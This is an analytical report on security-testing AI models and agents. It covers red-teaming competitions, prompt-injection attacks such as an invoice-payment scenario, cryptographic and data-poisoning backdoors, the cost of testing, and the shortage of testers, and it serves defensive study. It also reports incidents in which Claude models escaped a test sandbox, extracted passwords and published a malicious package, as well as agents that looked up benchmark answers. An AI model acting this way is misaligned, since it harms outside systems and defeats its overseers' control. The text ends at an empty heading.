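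Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and 40 challenges, and the participants beat every challenge. On a subset that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, as a group, 100%. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but it shows that people can find attacks where an automated attacker finds none.

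Defences still provide some protection. Nasr and colleagues, who assumed attackers with large resources, say that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. Newer models have improved too. In Schneier's figures, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for the best model from another developer. The figures appear to come from Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, and a determined attacker could make many more than 15 attempts.

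### What happens when hundreds of people attack

Public competitions resemble real attacks more closely than a fixed test set does. Gray Swan, a company that runs AI security contests, has hosted two large ones with published analyses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the one held in March and April 2025, which offered $171,800 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one limited to prompt injection. In most of its scenarios, participants also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack.

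| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models that withstood every attack | 0 | 0 |

In the later competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign of leveling off. If the participants had stopped earlier, they would have reported fewer successful attacks against the same models.

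Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, and participants broke it on 13 of the 37 behaviours that counted towards the results, leaving 24 clean results. If the attempts had been spread evenly, each behaviour would have received about 320, and the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.9% on the success rate for each clean one. The data don't properly support even that bound, because participants chose which behaviours to focus on and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

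A test's result can depend on a single skilled participant. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all submitted by one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Without that person, the test would have missed a weakness common to most of the models.

An attack found against one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, but none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, a weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI, a partner in the analysis, reports the same one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The developer of a weaker model therefore has to account for attacks that other people found against a stronger one.

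Zou and colleagues show how much a shared collection of attacks helps an attacker. They selected 4,700 attacks that had worked in their competition and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't taken part. The models violated their policies on 20% to 60% of behaviours when given one attack per behaviour, and most did so on nearly all behaviours when given ten. The success rate across all 1.8 million attempts in the competition, about 3.4%, is therefore a poor predictor of what someone with this collection could do.

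The later study's 95% intervals for its rates are narrow, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools, because the number of attempts is large. The intervals describe only the attempts these participants made, and a better-informed or more patient group could get a rate well outside them.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers often know less. The term reasonably describes the access participants had, but it is too strong because nobody has shown that these 464 people found the best attacks available. A tester who tries an effective attack once may also see it fail. Even on some of the most robust models, attacks that had succeeded once worked again only somewhat more than half the time.

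Gray Swan now repeats the competition, partly because fixed collections go out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, lists rounds in late 2025 and in five periods of 2026 up to August. It also describes a three-week public bounty on attacks against agents in commercial use.

### Backdoors

A patient tester has at least some chance of finding the jailbreaks and prompt injections that an attacker would find. A backdoor can remove that chance, because the person who planted it knows the trigger and needs only one attempt, while the tester has to search for it. If the trigger is one of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, any realistic number of tests will come out clean, and the results will look exactly like those for a model without a backdoor.

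Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, a cleverer search can't help a tester. Their most general construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check, for example, that a software update comes from its maker. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody without the key can forge one in a feasible amount of time.

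The attacker takes an honest classifier *f* and builds a second one, *g*, that also checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, *g* gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as *f*. Only the holder of the key can produce the inputs that open the backdoor. The theorem states that for every efficient algorithm *A* that can send inputs to both classifiers and see their answers,

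Pr[*A* finds an *x* with *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)] is negligible

where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the key length, and "negligible" means that the probability shrinks faster than one over any such power. The proof is short: an algorithm that found such an *x* would have forged a signature. So even a tester who has the clean classifier to compare with will find no difference.

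This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe, and that the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. A tester who can read the weights might well notice a signature checker among them. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second theorem for testers who see the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer networks. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple method in which a program picks most of the model's numbers at random and trains only the final layer. The attacker tampers with the random choice. Telling the tampered numbers from properly random ones is as hard as solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is believed to be infeasible for the same reasons as the problems behind some newer encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, under a different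 assumption. Nobody has proved such a result for language models trained in the usual way.

In practice, testers with access to a language model's internals have made progress against backdoors that come from training on poisoned examples:

- MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of models into which researchers had deliberately put backdoors. It separated inputs that set off the bad behaviour from inputs that didn't almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a standard measure. But it needs an input that contains the trigger, so it works as an alarm during use and can't clear a model beforehand.
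- Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, look for the trigger itself. They found that models often memorise their poisoned examples, so a program can extract fragments of them and test which fragments make the model behave in ways typical of a backdoor.

Neither result contradicts the theorems, because these backdoors were not built with cryptography. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) did use cryptography to build one in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, designed so that a tester with all the weights still can't work out what triggers it. A tester may find something suspicious in such a model without ever seeing what it does. A negative scan shows only that a model lacks the kinds of backdoor the scanner can recognise.

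### What a tester can report

According to Nasr and colleagues, the proper aim of a security evaluation is to try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail. Readers can judge that failure only if they know how hard the testers tried, so the testers have to report four things.

The report should give the number of testers, their experience, the hours they spent and the computing time for any automated search. It should also state whether they adapted their attacks to this system or reused old ones, since CAISI's rates of 11% and 81% came from different attacks on the same model.

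Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the final output, those who also see the model's scores for possible outputs, and those who have the weights. Testers should also state whether they knew about the defences. It's sensible to give testers more access than a real attacker is likely to have, because the National Academies warn that capable adversaries may know a system better than its evaluators do.

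Damianakis and Psounis recommend stating the number of attempts behind every rate. It should also be clear what the denominator counts. In the later Gray Swan competition, participants submitted only 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

**The rate with its interval.** This should include separate results for each type of harm and the bound for any scenario with no successes.

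A report that meets these conditions might read: "Four experienced testers spent 200 hours attacking the agent. They saw its outputs and knew its defences, but did not have its weights. They made up to 25 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and caused a forbidden payment in three scenarios (7.5%; 95% interval 1.6% to 20.4%)." If they had caused none, the rule of three would put the rate below about 7.5%. Both figures apply to scenarios like these 40 and to testers with the same skill, time and access. Neither figure shows whether the agent has a secret trigger.

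## What it costs to test a very large model

More clean trials support a stronger claim, but every trial of a language model costs money. An image classifier labels a photograph in a fraction of a second, so the researchers who studied neuron coverage could run tests on hundreds of sets of 1,000 images each. An agent may spend many minutes on one task and use a dollar's worth of computing, or far more.

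### A worked example

The cost of running the model is a product of four numbers:

cost of runs = cases × repeats × tokens per run × price per token

Suppose a company has a policy with 100 clauses, each forbidding one kind of behaviour. Its testers try 20 types of attack against every clause, for 2,000 cases in total. They repeat each case ten times because the model's answers vary, so they need 20,000 runs. If each run is a conversation of 50,000 tokens, the model processes a billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the runs cost $10,000.

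For an agent that processes a million tokens per run, the same tests cost $200,000. Agents use so many tokens because a language model keeps no memory between steps, so the program around it resends the whole history each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 44,000 at the forty-fourth. Over all 44 steps it reads 990,000 tokens, although the finished transcript has only 44,000.

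Providers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study of what it costs to run standard tests, reports that such tokens cost about a tenth as much. If the discount applied to all the repeated text, the agent's bill would fall from $200,000 to about $28,000. A quoted cost per test therefore means little unless the testers say how they counted repeated text. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which recalculated costs from 58,197 records of agents attempting tasks, warns that inconsistent accounting distorts comparisons between agents.

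The testers also have to judge the results. If a judge model is priced the same and reads all 50,000 tokens of each conversation, it doubles the chatbot's bill. For the agent, it reads only the 44,000-token transcript, which adds about $9,000. If people then review 5% of the transcripts at ten minutes each, the 1,000 transcripts take about 167 hours. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is $16,700, more than it cost to run the chatbot. Ten minutes is optimistic, because 44,000 tokens are roughly 33,000 words, which take over two hours to read. Reviewers would have to skim or rely on the judge model to point them to the right passage.

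| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Running the model | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Judge model | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Human review | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| Twelve full rounds a year (model and judge) | $240,000 | $2.5 million |

Ten repeats are also few, since ten clean runs of a case rule out only violation rates above about 26%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 300 clean runs of each case, which multiplies the cost of the runs by 30. The example also assumes fixed attacks. An automated attacker that made 25 attempts at each run, revising the attack after every failure, could raise the cost of running the agent to $5 million, not counting the attacker's own tokens.

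### List prices and actual bills

The price per token can differ more than a hundredfold between models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists prices for September 2025. A million input tokens cost $15 on Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A million output tokens cost $75 on Opus and $0.40 on Flash. With nine input tokens for every output token, the average price per million tokens was $21 for Opus and $0.13 for Flash. The chatbot tests would have cost $21,000 on Opus and $130 on Flash. The test has to run on the system that customers will get, so a company can't save money by testing a cheaper model unless it also plans to use that model.

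Kapoor and colleagues' costs are a useful check on the example because their project was almost the same size. They ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 and used about 2.5 billion tokens, which averages $1.84 and 115,000 tokens per run, or $16 per million tokens. At $1.84 each, the example's 20,000 runs would cost about $37,000. The benchmarks measured ability, so the $40,000 doesn't include paying anyone to search for attacks.

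Other recent figures are of similar magnitude. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks from the same leaderboard at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for a single pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and more than $2,200 for a pass through a related benchmark using the most expensive of three models. A team that tests dozens of versions during development pays this for each one.

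Gundlach and colleagues cite a much more expensive case, a December 2024 test in which OpenAI's o3 model, at its high setting, cost about $3,000 per puzzle. At that price, 20,000 runs would cost $60 million. They argue that many academic groups cannot afford independent testing at such prices, and that the work has therefore shifted to private firms, which publish only part of what they find.

Token bills also exclude engineering work. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week and running its tasks one after another could take weeks. They built a system that spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines (simulated computers) and finishes in hours. After spending a significant sum, they discovered that test data had leaked into one of the agents, so they had to discard its results.

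In a smaller project, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each, a number chosen to limit costs and fit the work into about 60 hours. Anthropic's service was overloaded for part of that time, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 4. An early draft counted the resulting error messages as safety refusals. Only an audit of the full logs revealed that Claude hadn't refused at all, so a team that skipped the audit to save money would have reported refusals that never happened.

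### Testing again after each change

When an engineer changes one function in an ordinary program, they can see from the code which other functions use it and rerun mainly the tests that involve them. Retraining a network can change all of its weights, and the engineer can't tell from the weights which tests to rerun. A new system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, affects every conversation, and a new tool gives attackers another action to try to trigger. The cautious choice after any of these changes is to rerun all the tests.

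The National Academies describe the same problem in cyber systems, where improving a system often means repeating a full evaluation. The problem is probably worse for language models because developers change them often. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged address without notice, and that intermediaries may serve a compressed version under the same name. A company that rents a model from a provider would therefore have to repeat its tests on a schedule, even if it had changed nothing.

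Running a small, fixed set of tests every day takes little compute and can at least show that something has changed, but it will miss changes that affect only behaviour the tests don't cover.

### Hours of expert attack

Experts who look for new attacks usually report their effort in hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

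The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that jailbreaking a model for certain malicious requests took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking one released six months earlier. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours. The Institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

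Better safeguards therefore make testing take longer. A team with two hours would probably have broken the older model and reported finding no vulnerabilities in the newer one, although experts could break both. As safeguards improve, finding no vulnerabilities in a fixed amount of time becomes weaker evidence that a model is secure, so testers who want comparable results have to test for longer.

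The effort also depends heavily on the topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. If ten of the example's 100 clauses took five hours each and the other 90 took ten minutes each, finding one jailbreak for every clause would take about 65 hours, including 50 for the ten best-protected clauses. If all 100 took five hours, the total would be 500 hours. These estimates cover only the time experienced attackers need to find a first jailbreak for each clause. Nobody can say how long it would take to find every jailbreak, and few people have enough skill to try.

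Prizes are one way to buy more attempts. The prize money in the competition that Zou and colleagues analysed came to about $86 per participant and ten cents per attempt. A bug bounty, in which a developer pays outsiders who report a weakness, also ties payment to results. Both are cheap per attempt, but the organisers have to check the submissions, and participants choose what to attack, so they may ignore a dull clause entirely.

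### Recording what happens inside the model

Testers who use neuron criteria need the model's activations as well as its answers. Suppose a model produces a million activations per token. Over 50,000 tokens, at two bytes each, one test produces

1,000,000 × 50,000 × 2 bytes = 100 GB

The 20,000 chatbot runs would produce 2 million GB of data, and the agent runs would produce 20 times as much. These figures assume a million activations per token, which is modest. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters has about 745,000 neurons as Ren and colleagues define them (32 layers with 23,296 each), and the largest models have far more parameters.

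Some criteria let the tester discard most of this data immediately. Neuron coverage needs only one bit per neuron to record whether any test has activated it, so a million neurons need 125 kilobytes. But a tester who keeps only those bits must rerun the tests to try a different threshold or apply another criterion.

Several criteria also need profiling, which means running the model over its training data to record how its neurons normally behave.

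| Criterion | What the program keeps | Profiling needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | one bit per neuron | no |
| Top-k coverage | one bit per neuron | no |
| Multisection coverage | each neuron's range and the sections reached | yes |
| Boundary coverage | each neuron's range and whether a test went outside it | yes |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | each neuron's range and whether a test went above it | yes |
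| Surprise coverage | activations on the training data | yes |
| NLC | one number for every pair of neurons in a layer | no |
| Sign-sign coverage | one bit for every connected pair of neurons | no |

Criteria that avoid profiling can still need a lot of memory or computation. NLC needs a table of 100 million numbers for a layer of 10,000 neurons. Sign-sign coverage compares every test with every other, and 20,000 tests form about 200 million pairs. Ren and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their experiments because of its complexity.

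Profiling a large language model over its full training data is barely feasible. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, so a single profiling pass would take about a third of the arithmetic used in the original training. Wei and colleagues call the process intractable for models with billions of parameters. Outside testers usually can't attempt it because developers rarely release the training data. Ren and colleagues used task-specific training sets, the smallest of which had 25,000 texts.

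A tester could profile a small sample instead, but it will tend to miss each neuron's lowest and highest activations, which the three range-based criteria depend on. The recorded ranges are then too narrow, so the criteria count ordinary inputs as reaching unusual activations. RACC takes far less computation because it needs only its small calibration set.

Developers can also build some of the tools for examining a network's internals once and share them with everyone. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced an open set of these interpretability tools for the whole Gemma 3 family of models. Testers of a different model would need tools fitted to that model.

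### Keeping the test contained

An agent that is good at hacking can harm outsiders during its own security test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

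A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, left the models with internet access, although they had been told in their prompts that they had none. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the roughly one hour it was online.

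Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began the search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says it had since restarted them under stricter conditions. It now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

- Run the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
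- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it doesn't.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if it leaves the agreed scope.

Anthropic doesn't say what this costs, but the cost model gives some idea. A monitor that reads each agent transcript once at the end adds about $9,000 to the cost of the example. A monitor that must approve every action may need to reread the history at every step, just as the agent does. At the same price per token and without a discount for repeated text, that would add another $200,000. Simple rules, such as blocking all unknown network addresses, are much cheaper, and testers can use them alongside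 the monitor.

The incidents also show that a 5% review is an unreliable way to find rare events. A random sample of that size would have had a 74% chance of missing all six runs. Reading all 141,006 transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken one person 23,500 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. Anthropic admits that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, automatically and after the fact. A 5% sample is adequate for checking whether a judge model is accurate on ordinary runs, but finding a single dangerous run requires monitoring every run.

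Containment also makes tests less realistic. Testing an agent without internet access can't establish how it would behave with access, and Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need a connection. It plans to decide with its partners whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. It has also added tests that target the behaviour behind the incidents, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. All of this is Anthropic's own account, and it was planning an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR.

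### Cheaper tokens

Falling prices are the strongest reason to expect lower costs. Gundlach and colleagues combined historical token prices with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks, from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. If it kept falling fivefold a year, the $200,000 agent test would cost $40,000 after one year and $8,000 after two, provided the company was satisfied with the same level of ability.

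Companies often want the newest model, however, and the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if, for example, the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much computing, the bill still rises tenfold. Newer models tend to be larger and to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

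Both trends are uncertain. Prices for SWE-bench Verified fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year, but the 90% interval runs from 0.68 to 32, so they may not have fallen at all. The frontier trends are based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Still, the two trends are compatible, and together they suggest that testing gets cheaper for last year's model but not for this year's.

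Cheaper tokens also help attackers. Erdem cites an automated hacking system that broke into 60% of the practice machines it attacked, at $0.30 to $0.60 per run. If lower prices let testers and attackers increase their attempts at the same rate, testers gain no advantage.

### Automated attackers and reviewers

Automation replaces some hours of expert work. The Star reported that when a model refused to give instructions for making a lethal mixture, the AI Security Institute's red team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it complied. In February 2026 the Institute introduced an automated technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a program can run overnight and repeat the same search on every new version of a model.

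Somebody still has to design the search, and may have to redesign it when defences change. Programs also miss attacks that people find, as happened in the contest Nasr and colleagues ran. Programs can sensibly repeat known kinds of attack after each change, with experts reserved for finding new ones.

The savings are probably larger in reviewing. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help inspect the logs from four benchmarks. They found agents that had looked up benchmark answers online and others that had booked flights with the wrong credit card, neither of which could have been detected from the scores alone. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within a day of starting its search, far faster than people could have read the transcripts.

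Automated review reduces the hours a team spends reading transcripts, but people still have to investigate what it flags. Anthropic says that when its monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. A team therefore has to set aside enough time to investigate flags properly.

### Smaller tests and stand-ins

Some researchers also reduce testing by choosing a subset of tasks that ranks agents in the same order as the full benchmark. EarlyEval stops a run once it can predict the outcome from the first steps. On three benchmarks, it substantially reduced token use while preserving the rankings and each agent's success rate.

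These methods suit a buyer who is choosing between agents, but they're riskier for security, where the aim is to find individual failures. If a violation occurs in only one of the example's 2,000 cases, a random tenth of them has a 90% chance of leaving it out. If all the agents share that violation, it doesn't change their ranking. Stopping early can also miss a failure, because an agent can behave normally for 40 steps and send the stolen file at the forty-first.

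Testers can develop attacks cheaply on a small model, and some may also work on the large one. But results from the small model can't show that the large one is secure, because attacks that work on a weak model may fail on a strong one, as happened in the Gray Swan competition.

Even a small cut to what a model sees during a test can change the result. To stay within token limits, Erdem sent the three commercial models little more than the last five exchanges of their history, while a small open model that ran locally kept everything. The local model tried passwords from one service on another in 57% of its runs, while Claude and Gemini never did. The shorter history can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini had the same limit and reused passwords in 49% of its runs. But a model can't reuse a password that the test program has deleted from its history, and a real attacker might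 pay for the extra tokens.

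## The shortage of testers who know both AI and security

A larger budget pays for more test runs, but someone still has to choose the attacks and decide what to repair when one works. For an AI agent, that person needs to know both how attackers get into computer systems and how training shapes what a model does. People usually learn the first as security testers and the second as machine-learning specialists.

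### One attack and two diagnoses

Suppose a company's agent reads suppliers' invoices from e-mail and pays them. An attacker sends an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier, with a note that the supplier's bank details have changed. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The mail server accepts the message, which contains no malicious file or link.
2. The program around the model adds the text to the model's input, next to the user's request to pay this week's invoices.
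3. The model writes one command to change the account number and another to pay.
4. The payment tool checks that the agent may pay suppliers, finds that it may, and sends the money.

A security tester will notice that a stranger's text can reach a tool that moves money. This resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the form's text to the database separately from the command, but a language model has no such separation. A tester who doesn't know this may recommend a filter for phrases such as "bank details have changed", resend the original e-mail and close the case when the filter stops it, even though a reworded e-mail would still get through.

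A machine-learning specialist will look at the third step. The developer may have trained the model to ignore text like "disregard your instructions", but this note reads like ordinary business correspondence. The specialist would naturally train the model on more examples of this kind and measure the attack success rate again. Even if the rate falls from 20% to 1%, the agent can still pay any account, so an attacker who sends 300 such messages has about a 95% chance of at least one payment, if the attempts are independent. The specialist may never test the calendar invitations and shared documents that also reach the model.

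Working together, they could make the payment code require a person's approval for any new account, and test that rule like any other code. They could then reserve the expensive attacks for mistakes the model can still make, such as paying a real supplier twice or writing a summary that misleads the person approving the payment.

Testing some policies requires a third kind of knowledge besides AI and security. If a policy forbids help with making a pathogen, only someone with training in biology can tell a working protocol from a confident but useless one. A lawyer may have to decide whether a reply counts as legal advice, and a fluent speaker of the language may have to decide whether a phrase is a threat. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) advises red teams to consult chemists or virologists about weapons and psychologists or sociologists about harm to users.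 Few people have all of this knowledge, so in practice organizations need to recruit a team whose members understand each other's work well enough to notice when they need each other's help.

### AI red teams and cyber red teams

Teams that know both AI and security seem to be uncommon. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams, which attack ordinary computer systems. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but no cyber paper did. None of the AI papers described scanning a system for weak points or exploiting its ordinary software. The split may partly reflect how the reviewers sorted the papers, and published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do.

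The table summarises the differences that Sinha and colleagues describe.

| | Cyber red teams | AI red teams |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the test | formal rules of engagement | few formal procedures |
| Choice of attacks | imitates a realistic attacker | often not tied to a realistic attacker |
| Typical flaw | an isolated mistake, such as a wrong access setting | behaviour that nobody predicted and few can explain |
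| Typical repair | a small change to the code | often none known |
| Reporting | established process for telling the maker first | no settled process |
| Tools | mature and shared | immature |

Some researchers argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming. Attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether it runs through the model or the software. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, but engineers can also build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls.

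Critics of this view, whom the paper cites, want separate bug bounties and reporting centres because they consider AI flaws fundamentally different. They also worry that forcing AI testing to follow cybersecurity practices will slow a young field. The lack of known fixes for AI flaws is good evidence that they are different. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity already has flaws that nobody can fully patch, such as Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors, and that engineers manage them by making attacks harder and adding layers of defence. This argument seems right for agents, which usually do harm through a tool that engineers can restrict, but it is less convincing for a chatbot that explains how to make a poison, because the explanation itself is harmful.

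Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity, but they think both fields define red teaming too narrowly. They say it began, with roots in Prussian war games, as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions and narrowed to finding clever ways to break a finished product. They distinguish testing the model from testing the whole system over seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the task needs AI at all and what the system must never do.

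For the invoice agent, that might mean asking why it can change bank details in the first place. Asking this at the design stage takes almost no effort, and testers would not arrive at the question through jailbreak attempts, however many they made. But a team that examines motives, law and social effects as well as software needs even more kinds of expert. Majumdar and colleagues cite research in which most employees who did red teaming had limited knowledge of languages, law, ethics or other cultures, and they note that most testing is in English only.

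Both papers argue a position. Neither reports an experiment in which a mixed team found more than two separate teams with the same budget.

### What the workforce surveys measure

Nobody appears to have counted the people who can attack both a language model and the system around it, so the evidence of a shortage is indirect. The most careful figures come from the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, which is based on representative surveys, interviews and job advertisements, mostly from 2024. It estimates an annual shortfall of about 3,800 people in a cybersecurity workforce of about 143,000. Advertisements for core cybersecurity jobs fell by 33% in a year, but in the UK government's *A new cyber profession for government* (2026), an official described demand as far greater than supply.

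The AI results suggest a narrower problem. Staff used AI in their daily work at 53% of cybersecurity firms, but only 42% of firms had trained anyone in how it works. About half had tried to recruit in the previous 18 months, and 15% of those had hired someone with AI skills, or roughly one firm in 13 overall. These figures don't show how many firms had looked for someone with those skills. Recruiters and employers said that few candidates had long experience and that some listed AI skills they barely had. One employer had seen advertisements asking for three years' experience of generative AI, and said that only people working for one of three companies could have it.

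A consultancy's survey for Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), describes a critical skills gap in the AI sector too, so security firms are presumably competing with AI developers for some of the same people.

Larger and newer surveys come mostly from organisations that sell training or certificates, and they are better as leads than as measurements:

- ISC2, which certifies security professionals, surveyed 16,020 of them in 2025. According to Verdict's *Filling in the cybersecurity resource gap with AI*, AI was the skill they named most often as critical (41%), but 55% said they had the right staff for the next two to three years.
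- The training company behind the SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) found that 60% of organisations considered missing skills a bigger problem than missing staff. The other 40% said the opposite. Among organisations that were adding roles, 34% had filled posts for AI security specialists and 32% had added AI security engineers.
- An industry group found AI skills in 28.5% of cybersecurity job advertisements in the G7 countries, up from 14.2% a year earlier, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026).

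The ISC2 and G7 figures put all "AI skills" in one category. An analyst who uses a chatbot to summarise alerts has AI skills in this sense but may not know how to attack a chatbot. SANS counts specialist jobs separately, but its figures don't show how many people in those jobs can attack one.

The NICE Framework, the official US catalogue of cybersecurity work, has a similar ambiguity. NIST maintains it, and employers and colleges use it to describe jobs and the knowledge they require. An earlier version, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA still displays, defined the AI security area as the ability to secure AI against cyberattacks, contain it and counter malicious uses. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) replaced this with the ability to understand AI systems and use them securely, which describes a careful office worker almost as well as a tester. The new version also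 added 70 statements of knowledge and 20 of skill.

NIST never meant the area to define a specialist job. NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* describes the area's contents as broad and basic, and suggests that specific jobs may need new or revised descriptions. The next update, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), added one job, in supply-chain risk. In October, Poireault (2026) reported in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* that ISC2 had since launched a coalition to map careers in AI security. Employers will find it hard to count the people who can do the job until they agree on what it is.

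### Too few people, or people in the wrong place

The shortage of testers is a particular problem for governments. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national-security experts between April and July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report broad agreement that the government lacks its own capacity to test AI systems. Respondents pointed to chronic underinvestment in testing and the lack of any independent process for it, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. They also feared that relying on the industry's experts would lead officials to regulate in the industry's interest.

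The survey collected informed opinions from people the institute sought out, but didn't count testers or vacancies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the work. The survey is good evidence that insiders see a gap, but underinvestment is a different problem from a lack of qualified people, and a testing post can be empty for several reasons.

| Cause of the empty post | What would help |
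|---|---|
| Too few people have both skills | training, and time to gain experience |
| Qualified people earn more at AI companies | higher public pay, or secondments |
| The work requires a security clearance | faster vetting, or moving some work outside classified systems |
| The tester cannot get sufficient access to the model | a contract or a law that requires access |

Training more people does little about the last three causes. A university group might have the skills to test an unreleased model but be unable to because the developer won't share it. A foreign biologist might be the best person to judge whether a model's reply is dangerous but be unable to get a security clearance. Many of the experts may already work for the companies that governments want to check, as the worry about relying on industry suggests. None of these surveys shows how much each cause contributes to the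 shortage. Britain's AI Security Institute does show that a government can assemble a skilled red team.

### Training and shared methods

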